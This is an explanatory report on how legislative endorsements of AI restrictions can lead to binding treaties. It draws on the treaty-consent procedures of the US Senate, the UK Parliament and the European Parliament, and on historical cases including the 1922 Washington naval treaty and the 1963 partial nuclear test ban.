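# How parliamentary calls to restrict AI become, or fail to become, binding international agreements

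## What parliaments can ask for and how a treaty is made

Members of parliament in several countries have called for limits on artificial intelligence (AI), and some want those limits set by treaty. In 2026, for instance, the European Parliament voted for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, as The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The question is when such calls lead to an agreement that binds states.

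That vote created no treaty and no duty to seek one. The executive, meaning the government of the day, normally negotiates treaties. A parliament can make a request before the talks, or approve or reject the result afterwards. Such a request is an endorsement, a public statement by individual legislators or a whole chamber that asks for a restriction or a treaty without creating a legal duty. A binding agreement is a treaty in force, with legal duties for the states that joined it. Some recent endorsements ask for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

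### The forms of endorsement

The weakest form of parliamentary call is a letter or statement that members sign as individuals. No chamber votes on it, and the government does not have to answer it. The British early day motion is slightly stronger. An MP tables a single sentence of at most 250 words for debate in the House of Commons, with no date set, and other MPs add their names. Few of these motions are debated, according to UK Parliament's *What are Early day motions?*, and most attract one or two signatures. TheyWorkForYou, a website that tracks MPs' activity, describes them as internal petitions. By convention, ministers, who would have to negotiate any treaty, do not normally sign, and neither do their parliamentary aides or the whips who manage party discipline. Even a long list of signatures is therefore evidence only of backbench opinion.

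A committee recommendation needs the agreement of the committee's members, who have usually taken evidence first. In Britain the government replies to committee reports in writing, so a recommendation obliges it to give reasons but not to act. The House of Lords International Agreements Committee published proposals for reforming treaty scrutiny on 11 September 2025. The government responded on 3 December, and the debate took place on 16 March 2026. In *Treaty scrutiny*, the committee's chair, Goldsmith (2025), complained that no government since 2019 had seriously engaged with earlier inquiries' recommendations on the subject.

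A private member's bill is a draft law introduced by a member who holds no government office. One member can introduce it, but it has no legal force at that point. To become law in Britain, both Houses must pass it and it must receive royal assent. It then binds the executive to whatever its text requires. Its place in the ranking is a little awkward because it carries less political weight than a passed resolution before anyone has voted on it, but far more once it is enacted.

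A resolution needs a majority of the members voting. In the US Congress, a "sense of the Senate" or "sense of the House" resolution needs the approval of one chamber, and a "sense of Congress" resolution needs the approval of both. Neither kind goes to the President for signature, so neither has legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that foreign governments watch these resolutions closely for shifts in American policy, and that federal agencies treat them as a warning that Congress may legislate next. The resolutions therefore have some influence, but it depends on Congress also having binding powers.

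The strongest form of request is a clause in a spending law. Both chambers must pass the law and the President must sign it (or Congress must override a veto), and a President who dislikes one clause cannot easily veto a whole department's funding. A clause that only records the "sense of Congress" remains an opinion even in an enacted law, but one that withholds funds is binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) reports general agreement that a treaty cannot itself appropriate money, because the Constitution reserves that power to Congress.

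Even a binding clause probably cannot force a President to open talks, because the Supreme Court has held that the President alone negotiates treaties (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). How far Congress can otherwise steer an agreement varies with the subject. It has broad authority over trade but little over the recognition of foreign governments (Congressional Research Service 2023). An AI treaty would involve both commerce and national security, and it is unclear how much authority Congress would have over it. Congress can still use any of these forms to prompt negotiations. vLex's comparative study *Procedure for making and ratifying international agreements* notes that the impetus for an American treaty sometimes comes from legislation or resolutions, and sometimes from a committee or a single member.

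### Six stages from a request to a treaty that binds the great powers

In the table below, ratification means a state's final consent to be bound by a treaty, usually given after its legislature has approved. A consensus rule lets any participating state block a decision. The great powers are the few states whose refusal to join would leave most of the activity unrestricted. For advanced AI, they include at least the United States and China.

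| Stage | What happens | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Endorsement | Legislators ask publicly for a restriction or a treaty | For a vote: the majority, or whoever controls the chamber's timetable. For a letter: nobody |
| 2. Adoption by an executive | A government makes the request its own policy and takes it to other states | The head of government, or a ministry with enough weight |
| 3. Negotiating mandate | States formally decide to start drafting, and fix the subject, deadline and legal status | Any one state under a consensus rule; otherwise a blocking vote |
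| 4. Agreed text | Negotiators settle the wording | Any one state under a consensus rule; otherwise states whose absence would make the text pointless |
| 5. Entry into force | The treaty starts to bind, normally after a set number of ratifications | Legislatures that refuse approval, and executives that never complete ratification |
| 6. Great powers bound | The states that matter most to the activity join | The executive or the legislature of each great power |

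Stage 2 is the only stage with no formal procedure. No rule sets a deadline for a government to accept or reject its parliament's request, so the request can lapse without anyone recording a decision. A treaty can also reach stage 5 without reaching stage 6. It can enter into force among states that never had the weapon in question, and so score five out of six, while changing little about who holds the weapon.

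### Three ways for a legislature to consent

In the United States, the executive negotiates and signs a treaty, the Senate votes on whether to consent, and the President then ratifies it. The Senate does not ratify treaties, despite common usage, as the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* points out. Consent takes two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block a treaty when all 100 take part. The Senate may also attach conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify. The cloture rule, which lets three fifths of the Senate end a debate, also applies to treaties (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but because consent already takes a larger majority, opponents can use debate to delay a treaty more than to defeat it. Opponents can often block a treaty without a vote, because one that the Foreign Relations Committee does not report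 stays before the committee in the next Congress, as Palmer (2007) explains, and can remain there for years.

Presidents can make international agreements without submitting them to the Senate as treaties, and according to Mulligan, most American international commitments are made this way. Both chambers approve some of these agreements through ordinary legislation, while others rest on the executive's signature. All the binding ones count as treaties under international law, even if American lawyers call them something else.

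British ministers negotiate, sign and ratify treaties, and Parliament has a chance to object before ratification. Under the UK Parliament's *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister lays the treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days, and if neither votes against it, the government may ratify it without a vote in favour. If only the Lords object, the government may still ratify once a minister has explained why it should. If the Commons object, the minister's explanation starts a second period of 21 sitting days, and the Commons must vote against the treaty again to block ratification. The Act also lets a minister skip the waiting period in exceptional cases, unless either House has already voted against the treaty.

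According to the official notes to the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a Commons vote against a treaty makes ratifying it unlawful. Emily Thornberry and Lord Goldsmith, who chair the two Houses' main committees on the subject, wrote in PoliticsHome's *Our Parliament has little influence over UK treaties* that Parliament cannot block a treaty under the Act. Both are partly right, because the vote does bar ratification, but only temporarily. Keeping the bar in place takes a majority willing to vote no repeatedly, in debating time that the government controls. The Commons has never voted against a treaty. The Lords has done so once, in January 2024, against the asylum agreement with Rwanda. Britain is unusual in giving its parliament so little power over treaties. Thornberry and Goldsmith cite evidence that 148 countries have a constitutional requirement for parliamentary approval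 of some or all treaties.

The European Parliament can block the EU from joining some international agreements on AI. Under Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2008), the Council, where the member states' governments sit, authorises negotiations and sets directives for the negotiators. It needs Parliament's consent to conclude many kinds of agreement, including those in fields where Parliament shares in making ordinary EU law. Agreements that relate exclusively to foreign and security policy are exempt, according to the wording reproduced in Lewik's *Consent of the European Parliament when negotiating international agreements*, and a pure arms-control treaty on military AI might well be one of these. Parliament used its power of consent on AI in March 2026, when it voted by 455 to 101 to let the EU join the Council of Europe's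 AI convention, as European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported.

The European Parliament rarely vetoes international agreements. Marine Bardou reviewed all 344 agreements that needed its consent between 2009 and April 2023. *Quiet early bird or loud late riser*, SciPod's summary of the work, argues that Parliament's resolutions influence negotiations because it could later veto the agreement. British early day motions are not backed by a veto.

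### The two-level game

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard explanation of why a government would care in advance what its legislature might accept. A negotiator has to reach a deal with foreign governments (Level I) that is also acceptable to the people at home who must approve it (Level II). These include legislators, but also ministries, interest groups and sometimes an army. Putnam calls the set of all agreements that would win approval at home the "win-set". A deal is possible only where the parties' win-sets overlap. The choice at home is between the negotiated text and no agreement at all, since any amendment reopens the talks with everyone else.

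Large win-sets make agreement more likely, but a small one can help a negotiator bargain. During the Panama Canal talks, the US Secretary of State repeatedly told the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators. If a win-set shrinks too far, it no longer overlaps with the other side's, and the talks fail. Putnam expects this to be a particular problem with self-sufficient countries such as the United States, where most citizens lose little if there is no agreement. He predicts that such countries will sign fewer agreements and drive harder bargains.

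On this account, an endorsement gives early information about the win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified at home. A government can learn from it that a treaty would pass, and foreign governments that they can rely on that government's signature. Putnam distinguishes voluntary defection, in which a state cheats on a bargain, from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator signs in good faith but the legislature refuses to ratify. A strong endorsement by the chamber that will later vote reduces the fear of involuntary defection.

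How much a show of support reduces that fear depends on the voting rule. Putnam gives the example of a legislature considering two possible treaties, A and B. 45 percent of members prefer A to no treaty and no treaty to B. Another 45 percent prefer B to no treaty and no treaty to A. The remaining 10 percent prefer B to A and A to no treaty. Under simple majority, both treaties are in the win-set, because each beats no treaty by 55 to 45. Putnam's point is that a divided legislature can leave a negotiator more room than a united one. But under the Senate's two-thirds rule neither treaty would pass, so the win-set would be empty even though every member could honestly sign a letter asking for "a treaty".

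A parliament's general endorsement of restricting AI is weak evidence that it would approve a particular treaty. A resolution that passes the US Senate with 55 votes is 12 short of what a treaty needs if everyone votes, whereas a similar majority in the European Parliament would be enough for consent. In Britain, ratification is hardly ever in doubt, so an endorsement matters mainly as pressure on ministers to start negotiating. Campaigning can also make agreement harder. Putnam observes that politicising an issue often brings in groups who worry less about having no agreement, and that this seems to have reduced both sides' room to negotiate in the Panama talks.

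### Verification

A domestic vote cannot prevent other parties to a treaty from cheating. Parties check each other's compliance through verification, which can include inspections, declarations of what each side holds, or satellite monitoring. Verification also affects the domestic vote, because inspectors who can enter Russian or Chinese sites can normally enter American ones as well.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for both routine and "challenge" inspections of chemical facilities, faced this problem in 1997. The US Senate attached numerous conditions to its consent, according to the Congressional Research Service. If a company refused entry, the government would need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection and a criminal search warrant, backed by probable cause, for a challenge inspection. The Senate also directed the President to withhold part of the American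 contribution to the inspecting organisation if certain confidential business information leaked. A treaty that sent inspectors into private data centres would probably meet the same objections.

### The choice of cases and the causal test

The evidence comes from eight cases, ranging from the naval limits of 1922 to the superintelligence campaigns of 2024 to 2026. Each has a documented endorsement whose text and date can be compared with what governments did before and after. To cover failures as well as successes, the set includes the nuclear freeze campaign, which produced no freeze treaty, and the long talks on autonomous weapons. The selection is still biased, because historians write about requests that produced results or at least drew attention, and most early day motions and unread bills did neither. Any success rate among the eight is therefore likely to be higher than the rate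 for endorsements in general.

The six stages measure how far each case got. Whether the endorsement changed what the executive did, or only preceded it, needs a separate test. To credit the endorsement, we need evidence that the executive was opposed or inactive beforehand and acted afterwards, preferably with records in which officials cite the legislature's vote as a reason. The endorsement gets little credit if the government was already acting, or if a war scare, a budget crisis or a foreign proposal would explain the action equally well.

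A government's public statements are poor evidence of whether parliament pushed it into a treaty. Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus and pretended to the end that he was reluctantly giving way to foreign demands. In private he favoured the policy and, in the phrase Putnam reports, "let himself be pushed". A government that says parliament forced it to act may likewise have wanted the treaty all along. The pressure could still have mattered. Putnam concludes that Schmidt would have found the stimulus difficult and perhaps impossible to enact without the summit, though he concedes that such a counterfactual is hard to establish.

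## Naval limits: the Borah resolution and the Washington treaty of 1922

The oldest of the eight cases reached all six stages. U.S. Senator William Borah proposed naval talks in 1920, and by 1923 a treaty limited the battle fleets of the five leading naval powers. Historians disagree about how much Borah contributed to this outcome.

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan had the three largest navies. They had fought on the same side, but each now planned a much stronger fleet. American plans would have produced 50 modern battleships. Japan was aiming for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers (faster ships with similar guns), and in 1921 Britain planned four of each.

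### How the Senate came to vote 74 to 0

On 14 December 1920 Senator William Borah, an Idaho Republican, introduced a resolution calling for talks with Britain and Japan. According to EBSCO's article on Borah, he feared that the United States could become less secure if it stayed out of every effort to restrict future wars. The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) reported with approval that he wanted the three countries to halve naval construction for five years. Two weeks later the outgoing Navy Secretary, Josephus Daniels, also urged a conference, even though the navy was still expanding, according to Century Ireland's *America increases naval expenditure while calling for worldwide disarmament*.

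The Foreign Relations Committee approved an amended version of the resolution in January, the Evening Post reported in *Reduction of Programmes* (1921). On 21 February, Senator Reed Smoot of Utah prevented a vote by objecting to further consideration, according to the newspaper report *Smoot Bars Vote on Borah Proposal*.

Warren Harding became President in March. He did not oppose a conference in principle, and in April he called for one in an address to Congress, according to ProQuest's *67th Congress*. But he did not want Congress to push him into it. Later that month Frank Mondell, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, warned that disarmament might fail unless it was handled extremely carefully, and indicated that this was Harding's view. The House rejected every disarmament proposal and passed the naval spending bill by 217 votes to 15, as the Evening Post's *U.S. Appropriations*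 (1921) reported. On 4 May the Senate Naval Committee rejected Borah's proposal in deference to Harding, according to JFK+50's *President Will Not Be Embarrassed by the House* (2021), a post on a history blog.

Borah then held up the naval bill. He and William King, a Utah Democrat, led an attack that had kept the Senate from voting on a single provision by 16 May, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Obstruction in Senate*. The navy needed the money for the financial year beginning 1 July. Within days Harding's allies agreed to support Borah's plan as an amendment to the bill. The Senate adopted it by 74 votes to 0, with 46 Republicans and 28 Democrats in favour, according to the newspaper report *Senate Approval for Disarmament* (1921). A cable in the Taranaki Daily News' *Disarmament* (1921) dates the vote to 25 May and reports that there was no debate because the administration had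 dropped its opposition.

The amendment "authorized and requested" the President to invite Britain and Japan to a conference, which was to agree promptly on substantial yearly cuts in naval spending and building for five years. It dropped Borah's 50 percent figure and left the size of the cuts to the governments. Although the request was part of a spending law, it did not oblige Harding to act.

The Senate was unwilling to disarm alone. On 24 May it voted 45 to 23 to keep the navy at 120,000 men, according to JFK+50's *Senate Test Vote Assures a "Great Navy"* (2021). A few days later, the Taranaki Daily News reported, it decisively rejected an amendment that would have let the President suspend construction until a conference met, and another that asked him to accept an invitation to disarmament talks from the League of Nations. Senators voted for both talks and a big navy in the same week,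 so the 74 votes for the Borah resolution are weak evidence of how deep a cut they would have accepted.

### The British reaction and the House vote

The British government had noticed the vote within five days. On 30 May Joseph Kenworthy, an MP and former naval officer, asked the Prime Minister, David Lloyd George, whether Parliament should pass a similar resolution and whether Britain would stop building warships in the meantime. According to Hansard (1921), the official record of debates, Lloyd George replied that he had observed the Senate's proceedings but had received no invitation from the President. Other MPs shouted "No!" to a similar resolution. On construction, Lloyd George said that everything depended on whether the Americans put the resolution into operation. He also agreed with another MP that it did not cover ships already under construction. The British government treated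 the vote as a sign of what Harding might do and did not change its policy until he acted.

On 27 May Mondell conferred with Harding and confirmed that the president still opposed the amendment, according to JFK+50's *President Harding Opposed to Borah Proposal* (2021). On 6 June the House Foreign Affairs Committee offered a substitute that simply endorsed Harding's declared purpose of calling a conference, which would have left the initiative with him. Every Republican on the committee voted for it and no Democrat did, according to a newspaper report headlined *Joint Resolution Reported to House Displaces Borah Amendment*.

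By the end of June he had stopped fighting over the wording. He wrote to Mondell that he was "vastly more concerned over the favorable attitude of Congress" than over the form it took. The House then adopted Borah's amendment by 330 votes to 4, according to a cable in the Taranaki Daily News. The vote was probably on 29 June, since a roll call on another amendment to the same bill is listed under that date in Voteview's *67th Congress > House > Vote 56*. According to Voteview's *67th Congress > Senate > Vote 72*, the Senate approved the final bill by 43 to 7 on 6 July, and it became law on 12 July.

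### The conference and the terms

Before the bill became law, Harding's Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, informally asked Britain, France, Italy and Japan on 8 July whether they would attend a conference on limiting armaments. Britain accepted orally two days later, the American ambassador reported in a telegram, *The Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey) to the Secretary of State* (Harvey, 1921). At Britain's suggestion, Hughes added Pacific and Far Eastern questions to the agenda, but Japan was reluctant to discuss them. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Harvey)*, Hughes remarked that the press knew everyone else had accepted, and that opinion would almost certainly turn against Japan if it stayed away.

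The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. In the first session Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to battleship construction. He also proposed that the three largest navies scrap existing and unfinished ships until the United States and Britain each had about 500,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 300,000. Wilson and McBride (2023) note in *Washington Disarmament Conference* that these proportions roughly matched the fleets' existing strength, so Hughes was asking each navy to shrink without losing its rank. The five powers signed a treaty close to his proposal on 6 February 1922.

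| Party | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Writers usually give the capital-ship ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although the treaty's tonnage totals put France and Italy closer to 1.67. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States had to scrap 30 built or planned ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17. The ten-year building holiday had a few exceptions. Japan insisted on keeping its newest battleship, the *Mutsu*, which Japanese schoolchildren had helped to pay for. In return, the Americans could finish two comparable ships and the British could build two.

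The US Senate took up the treaty in March 1922 and, according to Wilson and McBride, consented to it with one dissenting vote. The treaty entered into force on 17 August 1923, 32 months after Borah introduced his resolution.

### Why three rivals agreed

The main reason was money. Britain was heavily in debt and in recession after the war, and its government was cutting budgets. War with the United States looked increasingly remote, so it was hard to justify paying for a race against the American fleet. When Harding announced the formal invitations in August, he argued almost entirely from cost. Productive labour was "staggering under an economic burden too heavy to be borne", according to the White House press release (1921).

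The Japanese navy was split over the American proposal. Its planners believed they needed a fleet 70 percent as large as the American one to win a war, and Hughes was offering 60 percent. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, wanted to refuse. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who headed the delegation, reasoned that Japan would lose an unlimited arms race against a much larger economy. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw an advantage in the limits, because they would also reduce the American fleet that threatened Japan. Britain and the United States also promised not to build new bases or fortifications across much of the Pacific, which left Japan the strongest power in the western Pacific.

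The United States could have outbuilt both Britain and Japan if Congress had paid for it. Congress had disapproved of the 1919 expansion plan, and voters had little appetite for a huge peacetime navy, but both chambers still passed large naval bills in 1921. Their reluctance seems to have been more about the fleet of the later 1920s than about ships already under construction. This helped Hughes, because he could offer to scrap ships that Congress might never have paid to finish, while the British and Japanese could not count on Congress refusing. According to Wilson and McBride, Harding had told Hughes to make clear that the United States would be a serious competitor if diplomacy failed.

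### Compliance without inspectors

The treaty provided for no inspections, but the parties could check compliance mostly by counting ships. It named every capital ship that each navy could keep, set out when the navy could replace them, and described how to put the rest beyond military use. Each party also had to tell the others when it began a replacement and how large the ship would be. New battleships were hard to hide because they took years to build in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch, and in most of these countries a parliament had to approve the money in public.

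An attaché could see that a cruiser existed but could not easily tell whether it displaced 10,000 tons or 11,000, and Italy repeatedly built ships over the limit. Even a plain violation had few consequences. In 1935 France began a battleship that took its new construction above the permitted total. Britain objected, and France replied that Britain had just signed a naval agreement with Germany that undid the limits in the Treaty of Versailles. Still, the parties largely respected the limits on battleships until the mid-1930s.

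### Cruisers, and the end in 1936

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Britain wanted to abolish the submarine and France demanded 90,000 tons of them, so the conference set no limit on them. The treaty capped individual cruisers at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but navies soon treated the maximum as the standard size and competed in cruisers instead of battleships.

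Britain, Japan and the United States tried to close this gap at Geneva between 20 June and 4 August 1927. France and Italy stayed away. The Americans proposed 300,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain, and insisted on 25 ships of the largest size. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, totalling 560,000 tons, to protect the empire's trade routes, and the talks failed. A conference in London succeeded in 1930 by allowing the Americans more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones. By then the Wall Street crash had given both governments another reason to save money.

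Japan's navy had never accepted the ratio, and by the mid-1930s Japan and Italy had renounced the treaties. The Washington treaty expired on 31 December 1936. A replacement signed that year had little effect without Japan or Italy.

### How much credit Borah deserves

Borah seems to have forced Harding to commit publicly to a conference he was already leaning towards. The evidence for Borah's influence is strongest in May 1921. At the start of the month, a Senate committee rejected his proposal because Harding wanted it to. About two weeks later, with the naval bill stuck, Harding's allies gave way on an amendment, and the obstruction is the obvious explanation. But in April Harding had already called for a conference, and his objections, as Mondell relayed them, were about how the matter was handled.

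By July Harding faced other pressures. The British government had been considering a similar conference, and Britain's alliance with Japan, which worried the American government, was up for renewal. Wilson and McBride write that Harding decided to act first and try to prevent that renewal. When news of the American proposal reached London, the Australian prime minister, W. M. Hughes, was delighted. "We have got all we set out to get," he said, according to the Dominion's *Conference at Washington* (1921). A conference of some kind was therefore likely even without Borah, though a British one might have given the Pacific priority over naval cuts.

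Historians also disagree about the Senate's role. As Wilson and McBride summarise them, John Chalmers Vinson's *The Parchment Peace* argues that control of foreign policy shifted from the executive to the Senate in these years, while Betty Glad's study of Hughes stresses how far he agreed with the activist senators and plays down the friction. According to a U.S. Navy history, Harding had his own reason to act, since he could gain political capital from a popular cause. Vinson's view fits the events of May better than those of July. The treaty's terms owed more to Hughes than to Borah, who had asked for yearly cuts by three powers, whereas Hughes obtained immediate scrapping by those three and limits on five. Borah also opposed settling Pacific disputes before disarming, arguing in *William E. Borah on the Necessity for Naval Disarmament, September 1921* that this would mean no disarmament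 at all. The conference dealt with the disputes and disarmament together.

The case that the organised peace movement caused the conference is weaker. Churches petitioned Harding in May, but the main coordinating body, the National Council for the Reduction of Armaments, grew out of a meeting on 8 September 1921, four weeks after the formal invitations. Its campaign could help the treaty only once talks were under way. By mid-December an advisory committee to the American delegation had received petitions and letters representing about 12 million people, most of them in favour of cuts.

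Borah's vote probably also made other governments more willing to trust an American signature, though this is harder to document. They had good reason to doubt one, because the Senate had refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920. In May 1921, 74 of the 96 senators voted for naval talks, ten more than the two-thirds a treaty would need with every senator voting. Harding's delegation also included Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Oscar Underwood, a leading Democrat, so foreign negotiators could see that two of the men who would have to get the treaty through the Senate were helping to write it.

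## Nuclear tests: the partial ban of 1963 and the comprehensive ban that never took effect

Four decades after Borah, Senators Thomas Dodd of Connecticut and Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, both Democrats, submitted a resolution on 27 May 1963 that called on the Kennedy administration to offer the Soviet Union a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. A treaty on nearly those terms was in force by October, but it did not cover underground tests. In 1999 the US Senate voted down a second treaty that includes them, and that treaty has still not taken effect.

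### The Dodd-Humphrey resolution

The sponsors had been on opposite sides of the test-ban debate. Humphrey wanted a comprehensive ban, while Dodd thought the administration's proposals for one were inadequate and doubted that the Senate would approve them. Thirty-four senators backed the resolution, according to the headline of a New York Times report, *34 Senators Ask New Push by U.S. to Limit A-Tests* (Finney, 1963). If Moscow refused the offer, the United States would still hold no tests in the air or under water for as long as the Soviet Union held none. Both sides could keep testing underground. The thinking was that an energetic American underground programme would push the Russians towards accepting inspections in exchange for a wider ban.

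The Senate seems never to have voted on the May 1963 resolution. Kennedy (1963), in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, sent on 8 August, wrote that the Senate had "passed" a test-ban resolution in 1959, but described the 1963 one only as "introduced". By then the treaty itself was before the Senate, so there was little reason to vote on a resolution asking for one.

The resolution also asked for something the executive had already offered. Eisenhower had proposed a limited ban in 1959, as had Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, in 1961 and 1962. In March 1963 Humphrey asked the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, whether a limited treaty might be worth trying. Rusk replied that the United States would move immediately but the Soviet Union was unwilling, according to the transcript in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Test Ban Negotiations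 and Disarmament* (1963). The White House did not openly endorse the resolution, though Finney thought it fitted a strategy of pressing Moscow.

Kennedy announced on 10 June that the United States would hold no atmospheric tests as long as other countries held none, which is close to what Dodd and Humphrey had asked for in their resolution two weeks earlier. The timing suggests that the resolution may have influenced him, but he cited it in August to show that the treaty had support in both parties. The resolution probably mattered most as evidence about the Senate, because Dodd's support indicated that a treaty allowing underground tests could win over senators who would have opposed a full ban.

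### What instruments could detect from abroad

Fallout had made testing a political problem. The three nuclear powers conducted 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified documents. The three powers stopped testing in late 1958 and began to negotiate a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

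Negotiators kept returning to the problem of detection. Wind carries radioactive debris from an open-air explosion across borders, where other countries can sample it. Debris from a deep underground explosion mostly stays underground, and foreign instruments pick up a tremor instead. Experts from both blocs compared detection methods in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. New American data then suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about telling underground tests from earthquakes. The data were wrong, but the correction came too late to help the early talks.

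By 1963 seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could detect tremors inside it, but it was hard to work out what had caused them. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US disarmament agency, told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations how his staff had sorted the roughly 170 tremors in and around the Soviet Union in a typical year. They ruled out tremors that were under the sea, those that were probably too deep to be explosions, and those in which the ground had first moved inward, because an explosion pushes it outward. That left between 30 and 40 that could have been tests. Only about ten of these had a seismic magnitude of 4.75 or more, which corresponds to an explosion of roughly 20 kilotons.

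To settle one of these cases, inspectors would have to visit the site and look for signs of a test. The United States wanted to inspect a sample each year, large enough that a government thinking of cheating would expect to be caught. The two sides never agreed on the size of the sample.

| Period | American figure (inspections a year) | Soviet figure (inspections a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 to 1961 | 20 | 3, then none from late 1961 |
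| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7, with Kennedy willing to consider 6 or 5 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | No new figure | None |

Burr and Montford explain that the figure of 20 inspections came from the idea of sampling a fifth of the unidentified tremors. Seven inspections for 30 to 40 tremors is about the same share. Rusk said that a much lower estimate of Soviet earthquakes had made the reduction possible, so the Americans had not lowered their standard as much as critics believed.

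A simple calculation shows how much the difference between seven and three inspections mattered. Suppose that inspectors choose at random among 35 unexplained tremors and always recognise a test when they visit its site. With seven inspections, they have a 20 percent chance of finding a single secret test and a 70 percent chance of finding at least one in a series of five. With three inspections, the chances fall to 9 and 38 percent. Real inspectors would do better because they would visit the most suspicious sites first. Three inspections might have been enough to deter a long series of tests, but they were unlikely to deter a single one.

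Part of the dispute over inspections came from a misunderstanding. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean had two informal conversations with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away thinking that Washington would accept two to four inspections, and on 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept what he took to be an American offer. According to the *Summary of Print Volume VII* from the State Department's Office of the Historian, Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten, of which only two had to be in areas without earthquakes.

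Even an agreed number of inspections might not have been enough. Rusk told the senators that a hundred inspections would be worthless if the rules on choosing sites, searching them and staffing the teams were bad, and the Soviet negotiators would not discuss those rules. He also conceded that the bargain was lopsided. The Soviet Union would give up secrecy and gain little, because it could already learn about American tests from an open society, with some help from spies. Khrushchev said the inspectors would be spies, and he had some reason to worry, since Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. In his memoirs Khrushchev gave another reason for his objection, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

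### The treaty of 1963 and the price of consent

Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until the late spring of 1963. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* recounts that on 2 July he said he would accept one because it would avoid the question of inspections. When the American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow on 15 July, he ruled out even a single inspection. The three governments agreed on a text ten days later. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and closely followed a US-British draft from August 1962. In the final bargaining, the Americans dropped a clause allowing peaceful explosions and the Soviet side accepted a right to withdraw.

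The Soviet government had changed its position far more than the American government had, and the Dodd-Humphrey resolution probably did not cause that change. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Khrushchev may also have wanted to isolate China, which was preparing its own bomb and bitterly opposed the talks. Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, held this view.

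Kennedy told the Senate that the treaty prohibited only tests "that we ourselves can police". He still had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, whose opposition would probably have defeated it. As late as April they had argued that only tests "in all environments" could keep American weapons superior. They supported the treaty in return for an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, concessions that undercut hopes that it would slow the arms race.

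The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1, Time reported. On 23 September the full Senate rejected, by 76 votes to 16, a reservation by John Tower, a Texas Republican, that would have delayed the treaty until the parties added on-site inspections (Voteview, *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*). The next day the Senate gave its consent by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. The treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963.

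The partial ban reached all six stages, although France and China stayed out and tested above ground until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Kimball and Boese credit it with greatly reducing fallout. They also argue that it weakened the case for a full ban by removing the part of the arms race that people could see and feared most. Testing continued underground for three decades.

### Congress and underground tests, 1973 to 1992

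On 20 February 1973, ten years after the partial ban, Senator Edward Kennedy submitted Senate Resolution 67 with 31 co-sponsors, including Humphrey, Joseph Biden and five Republicans. It asked the President to propose an immediate halt to underground tests, to last as long as the Soviet Union also refrained, and then a permanent treaty against all tests. The preamble, printed in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 67* (1973), noted that the United States had already committed itself to negotiating such a treaty and that seismologists had become much better at identifying underground explosions. The resolution went to the Foreign Relations Committee. Its 32 sponsors were well short of a majority, and even further from the two thirds needed to approve a treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed only to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons.

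Congress did more with a spending law. In 1992 Mark Hatfield, a Republican who had sponsored the 1973 resolution, and two Democrats, James Exon and George Mitchell, added a moratorium on nuclear tests to an energy and water spending bill. The measure stopped American tests for nine months and allowed only a small number afterwards. From 30 September 1996 it banned American tests unless another country tested. It also required the President to give Congress a plan for achieving a worldwide ban by the same date. President George H. W. Bush objected to the measure but signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator in Texas, a state he wanted to win in that November's election.

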